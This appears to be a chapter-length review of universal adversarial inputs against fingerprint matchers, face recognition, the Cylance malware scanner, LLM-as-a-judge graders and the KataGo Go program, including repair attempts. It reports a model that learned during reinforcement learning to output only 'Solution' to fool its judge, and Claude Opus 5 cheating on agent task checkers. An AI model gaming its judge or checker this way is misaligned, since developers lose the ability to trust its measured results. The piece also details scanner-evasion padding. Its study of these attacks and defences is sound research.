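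Wang and colleagues informed all four manufacturers of their results, but report no fix. Adding memory to every car would be a poor substitute, because memory makes fake signs more effective. For one pair of attacks from the same paper, they estimate that a printed fake stop sign would register on a new car model with memory 64% of the time, while a sticker would hide a real one only 12% of the time. Any defence added to such a car faces the same asymmetry. It has to work only once during the approach to stop a sticker from hiding a real sign, but throughout the approach to keep out a fake one.

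## Single inputs that pass many checks: fingerprints, faces, malware scanners and AI judges

A fingerprint reader decides immediately, and an attacker who fails can usually try again, whereas a sticker on a road sign has to keep working as a car approaches. Face recognition systems, malware scanners and AI models that grade other models' answers also decide what to accept. For all these systems, the equivalent of Schneier's hotel key card is a single input that is accepted for many users, files or questions. Researchers have found such inputs for all four kinds of system, and attempts to block them have had very mixed results.

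### Fingerprints and the match threshold

A phone that unlocks by fingerprint stores templates, which are compact descriptions of its owner's prints. When somebody touches the sensor, a matcher scores the new print's similarity to each template, and the phone unlocks if any score exceeds a threshold. The false-match rate is the share of pairs of prints from different people that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but rejects the owner more often.

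Phone sensors are small and see only part of a finger, so a phone stores several partial prints and accepts a match with any of them. Suppose that an input matches 1% of all templates and the phone holds 12. If the 12 comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{12}\approx 11.4\%.$$

With a second finger enrolled there are 24 templates, and the chance is 21.4%. This assumes that matches are independent, which favors the attacker. Partial prints of one finger overlap, so an input that fails to match one of them will often fail to match the rest. If one finger's 12 templates were identical, the chance of matching it would be only 1%, so the true chance for one finger lies between 1% and the figure that assumes independence.

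In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) looked for artificial fingerprints that match far more people than an ordinary print does. They trained a generator to turn 100 numbers into a fingerprint image. An evolutionary search then tried many sets of numbers, kept those whose images matched the most people, varied them and repeated this for three days. The search uses only the number of matches, so black-box access to a matcher is enough.

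They used half of a collection of 720 people, with 12 partial prints each, to search for artificial prints, and tested those prints on the other half. They searched with VeriFinger, a commercial matcher, and also tested the prints on two other matchers, Bozorth3 and Innovatrics. The table gives the share of people whom a single artificial print matched. The second column gives the chance that an ordinary print matches a person, calculated with the formula above.

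| False-match rate | Ordinary print, if independent | VeriFinger | Bozorth3 | Innovatrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4% | 76.7% | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.8% |

Bontrager and colleagues consider 0.1% a realistic setting. At that setting, one artificial print matched more than a fifth of the people on the matcher it was built for. They describe the print as about 30 times better than an average fingerprint on Bozorth3, but that figure seems to give the artificial print 12 chances to match and the ordinary print only one. If both get 12 independent chances, the advantage shrinks to between two and three times. A second artificial print, evolved from pictures of inked fingers, matched 90% of people on Bozorth3 at the 1% setting but only 11% on Innovatrics, which is about as many as an ordinary print might match.

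Bontrager and colleagues ran all of this on image files and did not make a fake finger or unlock a phone. They didn't set out to test a repair either, but their table shows the effect of one, which is stricter matching. Lowering the false-match rate from 1% to 0.01% cut the attack's success rate on VeriFinger from 77% to 1.1%, even though the team evolved a new print for each setting. However, they think the strictest setting would reject genuine users too often to be practical.

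### Master faces, the rebuttal and a revival

Face recognition systems also compare templates, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from photographs. Two photographs match if the cosine similarity between their lists exceeds a threshold. In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf applied an evolutionary search to a generator of artificial faces. Fewer than ten of the resulting faces matched over 40% of the people in LFW, a standard collection of photographs, on three recognition systems.

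Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues objected in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) that the 40% came from faces optimised on the same systems and people used in the test. Shmelkin and colleagues had reported 17% to 22% on people left out of the search, at a false-match rate of 0.1%. The systems were also old, one of them from 2009. Terhörst and colleagues tested the published master faces and another team's on six models from 2019 to 2021 and three larger collections of photographs. At the same false-match rate, the average master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about as many as an ordinary photograph of a stranger does.

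They also considered a system that separates people perfectly, so that no two people ever match. A master face could then match only people who are close enough to it but far enough from each other. If the system represents faces in two dimensions, that may be an eighth of everybody. But as the number of dimensions grows, the number of distinct people who fit in the whole space grows exponentially, much faster than the number who fit around one face. With the 128 or more dimensions that real systems use, the share becomes negligible. This result is extrapolated from at most ten dimensions and assumes perfect separation, which no real system achieves. Most of the published master faces look very old or very young, which suggests that the systems of the time separated people in those groups badly.

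The experiment shows that master faces built for older models don't work on newer ones. But Terhörst and colleagues did not build master faces for the newer models, and they accepted that master faces might still work on the model used to build them. A follow-up paper, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), did build them for more recent models and for systems that recognise 3D scans, and reports high impersonation rates.

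Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, found a way to build master faces for a system that the attacker can't inspect. Many companies don't run their own face recognition but rent it from a service such as Amazon Rekognition, and often say so publicly. The attacker can rent the same service and have it compare pairs of his own photographs. Each score reveals the cosine similarity between two templates. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the templates, the table of similarities is $S=A^{T}A$, and standard algebra recovers from it a matrix

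$$L=RA,$$

where $R$ is an unknown rotation. The attacker therefore knows every template except for which way the whole space is turned. Gupta and colleagues found that an unknown rotation defeats an attack on a model's internal representation, but here it makes no difference. A rotation preserves all the angles between templates, so it doesn't change which faces lie close enough to a given point to match it. The attacker picks the few points that cover the most faces in a public collection and then reconstructs a photograph for each.

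The next table gives results on LFW for one open-source model and Amazon's comparison service. Each figure is the share of people the attacker could impersonate within the allowed number of tries.

| System | False-match rate | Tries | Ordinary faces | Master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 0.1% | 5 | 0.52% | 2.74% |
| ElasticFace | 0.1% | 30 | 3.09% | 12.13% |
| ElasticFace | 0.001% | 5 | 0.008% | 0.076% |
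| Amazon | 0.1% | 5 | 0.49% | 1.37% |
| Amazon | 0.1% | 30 | 2.92% | 5.22% |
| Amazon | 0.001% | 30 | 0.041% | 0.114% |

The improvement of up to 9.5 times in the paper's abstract comes from the third row. LFW has about 13,000 pictures, so 0.076% is at most ten of them, and a factor based on so few successes is very uncertain. The Amazon figures are more modest, but obtaining them cost only about $100 in fees.

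These rates are for an attacker who claims to be one particular person. At a door that admits anyone on a list of $N$ people, he needs to match only one of them, and his chance is $1-(1-\rho)^N$, where $\rho$ is the rate in the table. This is the phone formula with people in place of partial prints. For a building with 1,000 employees, the last row gives about 34% for ordinary faces and 68% for master faces, again assuming independence. So even a false-match rate of one in 100,000 is too high for such a door if it allows 30 tries, with or without master faces.

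Paik and Hwang also confirmed much of the earlier rebuttal. Master faces built on a surrogate model, without using Amazon's service, succeeded against that service in 0.43% of cases with five tries, no better than ordinary faces. The same faces transferred somewhat to ElasticFace, succeeding in 1.04% of cases, compared with 0.52% for ordinary faces. The team submitted image files and did not attack any working installation, which might also check that a live person is in front of the camera.

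### A malware scanner that added up evidence

Antivirus programs used to rely mainly on lists of known malicious files. Cylance sold one that used a neural network, which could also flag previously unseen malware. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass it. The firm's post, *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), explains how the scanner extracted about 7,000 features from a program and used them to compute a score from −1,000 (certainly malicious) to +1,000 (certainly harmless). Many features depended on which strings, or pieces of text, the file contained.

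The scanner also had a short list of exceptions for programs that it had presumably misclassified in the past, and one of these was a popular online game. Skylight Cyber guessed that the developers had later retrained the network to accept the game, and that the network now gave too much weight to the game's text as a sign that a program was safe. The researchers appended strings from the game to a well-known hacking tool. The tool's score rose from −852 to +999, and it still ran normally. About 60 kilobytes of text were enough, and the same text worked for other programs.

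The method got that May's ten most common malicious programs past the scanner. In a larger test, adding several copies of the text made the scanner pass 88.5% of 384 malicious files. In the earlier invented table, this text would fill most of one column. Anyone could reuse it, and it worked on every computer that relied on this scanner alone.

Any score that adds up evidence for and against is at risk of failing this way, though neural networks need not. A linear classifier like the one in the dog example could give positive weights to features common in harmless files and negative weights to features common in malware. If a malicious program's own features add up to −8 and each harmless string adds 0.05, then 161 strings make the total positive. The attacker does not have to change the malicious part. He can make a file longer without anyone noticing, and the computer never executes the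 extra text, whereas changes to a picture would have to stay within a perturbation budget. Cylance's engine was more complicated, with three rounds of matrix multiplication and non-linear functions in between, but the gain from adding the same text repeatedly suggests that it behaved similarly.

A scanner that counted only suspicious features would be immune to padding. But it would raise more false alarms, because it could not clear a legitimate program that shares some features with malware, such as a remote-support tool.

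Cylance's owner, BlackBerry, disputed the word "universal". According to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the company said the technique got past only one of the product's components, and only in certain circumstances. But CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US body that tracks software flaws, reports that Cylance internally estimated a 50% success rate, and notes that the attack would take little effort either way.

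The company released a fix on 21 July, three days after publication. It added a check for tampering to the software that reads files, changed the model to detect when some features carry disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It told the CERT Coordination Center that the vulnerability was "fully remediated". The Center expected the fix to stop the published strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but doubted that it would cover them all. It thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. The Center based this view on experience with other neural networks and hadn't tested the new version.

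In September 2019 Skylight Cyber reported that the original trick still worked on the home edition. The vendor had told Skylight that the business edition was safe, but Skylight had no access to it and asked readers to check. The repair is therefore unconfirmed even for the known strings, and no one has published a test of new ones.

The researchers expected the same approach to work on other scanners that rely on machine learning, though TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this was unclear. Another vendor's scanner may well have its own weakness, but an attacker would have to study that scanner to find it, and the game's strings would probably not work there.

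### Empty answers that AI judges accept

Developers increasingly use a language model to grade the answers of other models. This judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and returns "yes" if the response agrees with the reference. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many judges also return "yes" when the response is a colon, a blank space or the words "Thought process:".

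They discovered this by accident while training a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each answer the judge accepted and 0 for the rest. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) because it had learned to write only an opening phrase such as "Solution", which the judge accepted.

They then tried ten such responses on a range of judges, using five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general knowledge. A false positive is an empty response that the judge accepts. The table gives the average false-positive rate over all ten responses and five sets, and the highest rate for any one response on one set.

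| Judge | Average false positives | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Developers trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to grade answers. The averages don't show how much results differ between subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted only 0.7% of the empty responses to one set of general questions but 28.2% of those to competition mathematics, so a developer who had tested it only on the general questions would have thought it safe.

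All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is unusual among universal attacks because nobody optimised the responses for any of the models, and the same few phrases worked on products from several companies. In the earlier invented table, they fill much of every row and column.

Empty answers that fool an AI judge are most dangerous when the judge supplies the reward for training. The model being trained tries millions of answers and repeats whatever gets rewarded, so it effectively attacks the judge over and over. If it solves a share $p$ of the problems honestly and the judge accepts an empty answer with probability $f$, the empty answer earns more reward whenever $f>p$. Claude 4 Sonnet, used as a judge, accepted "Solution" for 37.8% of the competition problems. A model that can solve 5% of them would earn over seven times as much reward by writing that one word. The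 hardest problems are therefore the most exposed, even with a fairly reliable judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, also identifies training as the setting where the weakness is most dangerous.

### A retrained judge

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by training it on examples of the failure, a simple form of adversarial training. They picked 20,000 answers at random from the 160,000 marked answers used to train Multi-sub RM and had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution to each question. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just announces what the solution will do, and added it to the original 160,000 as a wrong answer. None of these sentences matched any of the ten test responses. The team then trained two judges, both called Master-RM, on the combined collection.

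The smaller judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The larger judge, with 32 billion, accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% in the worst case. Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't fall. The smaller judge agreed with human markers about as well as Multi-sub RM (0.90 against 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and scored slightly better on a hard public test.

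Much of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, though. Qwen2.5 7B, the base model for both Multi-sub RM and the smaller Master-RM, accepted 12.6% of the empty responses. Training on the ordinary marking examples lowered this to 1.1%, and adding the 20,000 extra examples lowered it to 0.1%.

Simpler measures worked less reliably. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts raised the average rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions cut the rate for Qwen2.5 72B from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of general questions. A judge given an easy question may solve it, find that its solution matches the reference, and answer "yes" regardless of the response.

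A filter for the ten known responses would not have stopped the attack, because close variants also work. GPT-4o accepted "mental process" for 16.1% of the arithmetic problems, not much less than the 21.1% for "Thought process:". *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) gave the repair a better test. It collected hundreds of new tokens that fool judges and tried them on the published 7-billion-parameter Master-RM, which had seen none of them in training. Across four sets of questions, 421 tokens found in work on Llama and Gemma models produced false positives in 1.0% of cases on average. Another 416 tokens, found in work on Qwen models, did so in 3.8% of cases on average, and in 6.7% on the worst set. Master-RM is a Qwen model, so this is another case where a shared origin helps an attack transfer between models. The paper's headline comparison uses only the 1.0% figure.

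The repair has therefore held fairly well against variants, but these tokens came from a pool assembled for other judges, so this wasn't an adaptive attack. A model trained against Master-RM would search for weaknesses in that particular judge, and could move on to answers that aren't empty. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic marking, cites a model trained against a judge of reasoning steps. Rephrasing the model's answers erased 43% of its gain in reward. The model had evidently learned to write in a style that the judge scored highly, and training a judge to reject empty answers doesn't prevent that. Using several judges helps less than one would hope, because their mistakes coincide. The review reports that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes.

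### Known inputs and their variants

The four cases differ mainly in what happened when somebody made a new input.

| Gatekeeper | What changed | Published inputs afterwards | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint matcher | False-match rate cut from 1% to 0.01% | Not reported separately | 1.1% of people, down from 77% |
| Face recognition | Newer models | About as good as a stranger's face | About 2 to 9 times as good, if built for the target system |
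| Cylance scanner | Tampering checks, model changes, some features removed | Still worked on the home edition in September 2019 | No published test |
| AI judge (Master-RM) | Retraining on empty answers | 0.1% accepted | 1.0% to 3.8% accepted |

The newer face models made the old master faces useless and removed most of the advantage of new ones, though they weren't meant as a repair. Cylance designed its fix specifically to stop the attack, but the public evidence for the fix is the weakest of the four cases.

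The AI judge was probably the easiest to repair because an empty answer is never correct. Its training examples can therefore cover the whole family of empty answers without teaching it to reject good ones. Harmless strings are real evidence that a program is harmless, so a malware scanner that ignores them loses useful information. A fingerprint matcher has the same problem because an artificial print looks much like a real one to the matcher, and a threshold strict enough to exclude it also rejects some owners.

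None of these repairs went through repeated rounds in which an attacker studies the latest version and tries again. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes such a process for ordinary programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. A model attacks the checking program, repairs it, and then attacks the repaired version. Before this process, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, could cheat on 295 tasks. Afterwards, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them (68%) but still found a way to cheat on the other 94. Three attempts can miss a remaining weakness, since a trick that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time.

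## One strategy that beats superhuman Go programs, and three attempts at repair

Researchers used software to find a strategy that beats the strongest open-source program for the board game Go almost every time, although the software itself loses to amateurs. The Go program's developer then trained it to resist the strategy, and the researchers tried two more repairs. They trained a new attacker against each repaired version.

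Repair ought to be easy in Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) points out that Go programs play far better than people and that an attacker can only make legal moves. Resisting a hostile opponent is also part of playing well, so robustness doesn't fundamentally conflict with ordinary performance.

### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it even by moving first. Nobody can play out every possible capture, so strong players learn to judge which groups are alive from the pattern of stones.

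KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, does the same with a neural network. The network takes a board position as input and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. It learned by playing against itself. To choose a move, KataGo also runs a search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each such step is called a visit. From a position $s$, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

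$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

This is the standard form of the rule, which KataGo refines. $Q$ is the average estimated result of the continuations already explored after $a$, $P$ is the network's probability for $a$, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ is a constant. The rule resembles the slot-machine rule in X-Transfer, except that the network's probabilities determine how strongly the search favors a rarely visited move.

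Search makes KataGo much stronger. Tseng and colleagues estimate that its network of December 2023 needs only 64 visits per move to play better than any human. But both $Q$ and $P$ come from the network, so search corrects the network's mistakes only if it reaches their consequences. Suppose that a sequence of moves ends in disaster, and that at each step the search spends a tenth of its visits on the next move in the sequence. The position $d$ moves ahead then gets about $N\times 0.1^d$ of $N$ visits. With 4,096 visits, the search reaches between three and four moves along the sequence. With ten million, about 2,400 times as many, it reaches seven.

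### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second network, the adversary, by playing it against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The adversary started with random parameters and learned only from its own moves, not KataGo's, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so an attacker must be able to run that network on any position but doesn't need to see its parameters. A random player would lose every game against a strong KataGo, so the team began with early, weak versions. As the adversary improved, they moved on to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

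The first adversary exploited how Go games end and are scored. A game ends when both players pass, and human players then agree on which stones are dead. The computer rules that KataGo trained on count the board literally, so a player's territory scores nothing if doomed enemy stones remain in it. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed without removing them, then the adversary passed and won on points. Trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, the adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without search.

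Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hard-coded rule that prevents KataGo from passing until all its remaining moves lie inside territory that is safe beyond doubt. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, since the new version won 46% of 1,000 games against the old one when both searched 2,048 positions per move. A programmer could write this repair because the mistake could be described exactly, much like a fault in ordinary software.

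The team then repeated the training against the fixed program, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, which Go players call a cyclic group, around a small group of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would easily do, but it misclassifies the endangered ring as alive and plays elsewhere until it is too late. It then loses the ring and the game. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

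| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (with passing rule) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits (with passing rule) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits (original KataGo) | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits (original KataGo) | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits (original KataGo) | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Even so, ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so search isn't a practical defence. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and giving it more didn't help.

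Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later recalculated KataGo's training computing and got 10%. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, so its training was clearly not just a more efficient way to produce a superhuman player.

### From KataGo to other programs

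Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but remarkably high for a player that amateurs can beat. They are low partly because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and the predictions were often wrong.

People are much better than the adversary at using the attack against other Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions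 per move. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

Anyone can run the finished network automatically, but it works mainly on KataGo. The strategy behind it works on a whole class of programs, but using it takes a person who plays Go well. Schneier's key card has both advantages, since anyone can use it and it works on a whole class of targets. Retraining the adversary for each program could combine them here too, and would take computing time but no new insight.

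KataGo had been widely used by professionals and enthusiasts for about three years by then, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. As in Schneier's comparison with floods, the lack of known attacks was weak evidence that the program was safe.

### Why the network misjudges a ring

KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning each layer combines information at a point with information from nearby points. Tseng and colleagues report that Wu suggested such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups.

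A simplified example shows how a ring could defeat a local method of counting liberties. Suppose the total at each stone is the number of liberties next to it plus the total from its neighbour. This gives the right answer along a chain with two ends. In a ring, the total comes back to where it started and the method adds the same liberties again, so a group with few liberties appears to have plenty. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so a shortcut that fails only on them barely weakens a network's play.

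To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one position and broke it in the other. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same channels. These results narrow down where the network handles rings, but they don't explain what it computes there or why it gets the answer wrong.

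### What happened after each repair

The table shows the results of new adversaries against the repaired programs, with the unrepaired program for comparison. The last column compares the total computing used to produce each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computing used to produce the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 | Share of program's computing |
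|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, unrepaired | Original | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained original | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained again | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | "Gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such positions | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
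| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newcomer | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained original | – | – | 78% | 467% |

### Training on hand-made positions

Wu made the first repair. From December 2022, KataGo's public training run started 0.08% of its practice games from hand-made positions with a ring attack under way. He later added positions that Go players had found online, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. He kept this form of adversarial training mild to avoid weakening KataGo in normal games.

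The repair worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against the network of May 2023 even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. At 100,000 positions per move it won 17.5%, though in only 40 games. The retrained adversary still used a ring, with slight changes.

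By December 2023, KataGo had done over three times as much of this training as it had by May. Tseng and colleagues, who include several of Wang's team, retrained the adversary again, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. It built almost exactly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair left fewer shapes that worked, so the adversary had to specialise.

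They also trained an adversary from an early version that had not yet discovered rings, and it learned an unrelated attack, called the "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly offers two stones that an amateur would keep, apparently playing to capture one in return. But that capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves that are illegal for this reason.

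The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the number needed for superhuman play, but its success fell sharply beyond about 1,000 visits. The search example suggests that a moderately larger search finds the disaster because, in every gift game the team saw, it came a small, fixed number of moves after the mistake. In a ring attack, however, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

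In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network lost only 3% of games to the retrained ring adversary at 4,096 visits, down from 65%, and none of 200 games to the gift attack at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a large, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. They stopped training it while it was still improving because games against KataGo with more search had come to require a lot of compute.

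The May 2024 network had done nearly five times as much training on rings as the May 2023 network, yet it lost 75% of its games to its new attacker, compared with 47% for the earlier network. The two attackers differ, so this doesn't prove that KataGo had become weaker in such positions. But it doesn't support the hope that more training of the same kind would gradually solve the problem.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

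Wu's repair used few examples, and people had to design them. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a larger, more automated version. Starting from the June 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the original adversary, retrained the adversary against the result, and repeated this nine times. During its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

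With a search of 256 positions per move, the defender each time soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it stayed resistant to all the earlier ones. It rarely won every game, even though these adversaries otherwise play poorly. The final program still lost a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against.

The ninth attacker, which no later round of defence trained against, won 59% of games against the final program at 4,096 visits. All nine attackers used rings that varied in size, position on the board and the shape of the group inside. A person would see little difference between these rings, and someone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop them all. The program evidently didn't learn the general rule from the variants.

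A real attacker wouldn't have access to the intermediate programs, so Tseng and colleagues imitated one by taking the early adversary that didn't yet use rings and training it against the final program alone. It also learned a ring attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% of the defender's computing. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and its training had stopped making progress. Another adversary, trained from the original one, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the unrepaired KataGo, so the nine rounds made strong attacks harder to find from scratch.

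But the ninth attacker's success shows that strong attacks still existed. Tseng and colleagues also warn against concluding much from a stalled training run, because the original adversary made little progress for several hundred days of computing and then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep searches.

The repair made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The unrepaired version won 66% of its games against the repaired one at 4,096 visits each, although both were far stronger than any human.

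### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

If convolution caused the error, a different kind of network might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, in which a single layer can combine information from across the whole board, and trained it from scratch through self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

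The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, even though it had not been trained against it. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting, and found this the easiest of the attacks he tried on the repaired programs.

On an 11 by 11 board, the team constructed a winning position for Black that contained a ring. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. The program evaluated the rest of the position correctly, and the ring alone caused the error.

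The table's computing figure for this attack is high, over four times the transformer's, mainly because the transformer's own training was so short, and because the figure includes training the original adversary. The retraining alone took about 73% as much computing as training the transformer. So this experiment shows that the weakness exists in another kind of network, but not that exploiting it there takes little computing.

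Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause. They suspect self-play, in which a program only meets opponents with the same blind spots as its own. If neither side recognises the danger to a ring, neither sets the trap, so the training games contain few examples of it. They haven't tested this by training a program another way, such as against varied opponents.

The transformer result counts against the part of Wu's explanation about convolution. The rest may well be right, because a transformer can also learn a shortcut that works in nearly all its training games. Architecture may still affect how serious the weakness is. A small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained in the same way became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. They also cite ResTNet, a hybrid of the two designs, which its developers found more resistant, though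 not immune, to a set of ring positions. A much deeper transformer might do better, as Tseng and colleagues acknowledge, although the errors on small boards make this less likely.

Both networks became more vulnerable as they became stronger. The training that improved their normal play also produced the mistake, so training them for longer seems unlikely to remove it.

### What an attacker has to spend

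The repaired programs beat the original adversary nearly every time, though the transformer still lost to it occasionally. None resisted variants of that adversary, so none meets the standard for a repair set out at the start. The remaining question is how much more work the repairs create for the attacker.

Counting all training from the start, the original adversary took about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017. The large-ring adversary took about 3,700 days and the ninth attacker about 7,300. After the repairs, a strong attack took about 1.7 to 3.3 times as much computing as before and succeeded less often. This is an improvement, but most people would expect a repair to bring a far larger increase, such as from a minute to a year.

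An attacker who already has the earlier adversary needs much less computing. The large-ring adversary needed 293 further days of computing to beat the May 2024 network, or 0.7% of the computing used to train that network. Published attacks therefore reduce the computing needed for later attacks, even when they no longer work themselves.

Pelrine's attempts also show how hard the attacks are for a person to carry out. He needed over 20 tries to copy the specialised ring attack on the December 2023 network when it searched 512 positions per move. With the larger ring, he beat the same network on his third try, although it searched 4,096 positions per move. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo hardly searched.

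A repair may still be useful if it leaves each program with a different weakness. The evidence that repairs do this is mixed. The adversary retrained against KataGo's December 2023 network won only 5% of games against the program repaired over nine rounds. But the ninth attacker won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, though it had not been trained against that network. The two programs descend from the same public training run but were repaired separately, and one adversary could still exploit both.

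The computing requirements look better for a defender who keeps going. Over the nine rounds, defence took 282 days of computing in total, while the attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Wu's update of February 2024 also stopped two new attacks within months. A Go program's maintainer can thus answer each known attack with relatively little computing, but has to expect another. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability, and that producing the attacks is the slow step.

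### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

KataGo is still in use despite this weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes it as a state-of-the-art open-source program, but cites the attacks as evidence that such programs remain imperfect. The paper also notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn early, so rings aren't the only simple shape that a superhuman program has misjudged. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, uses KataGo as the opponent in its Go tasks, with a network of the same design as the two that Tseng and colleagues attacked in 2024.

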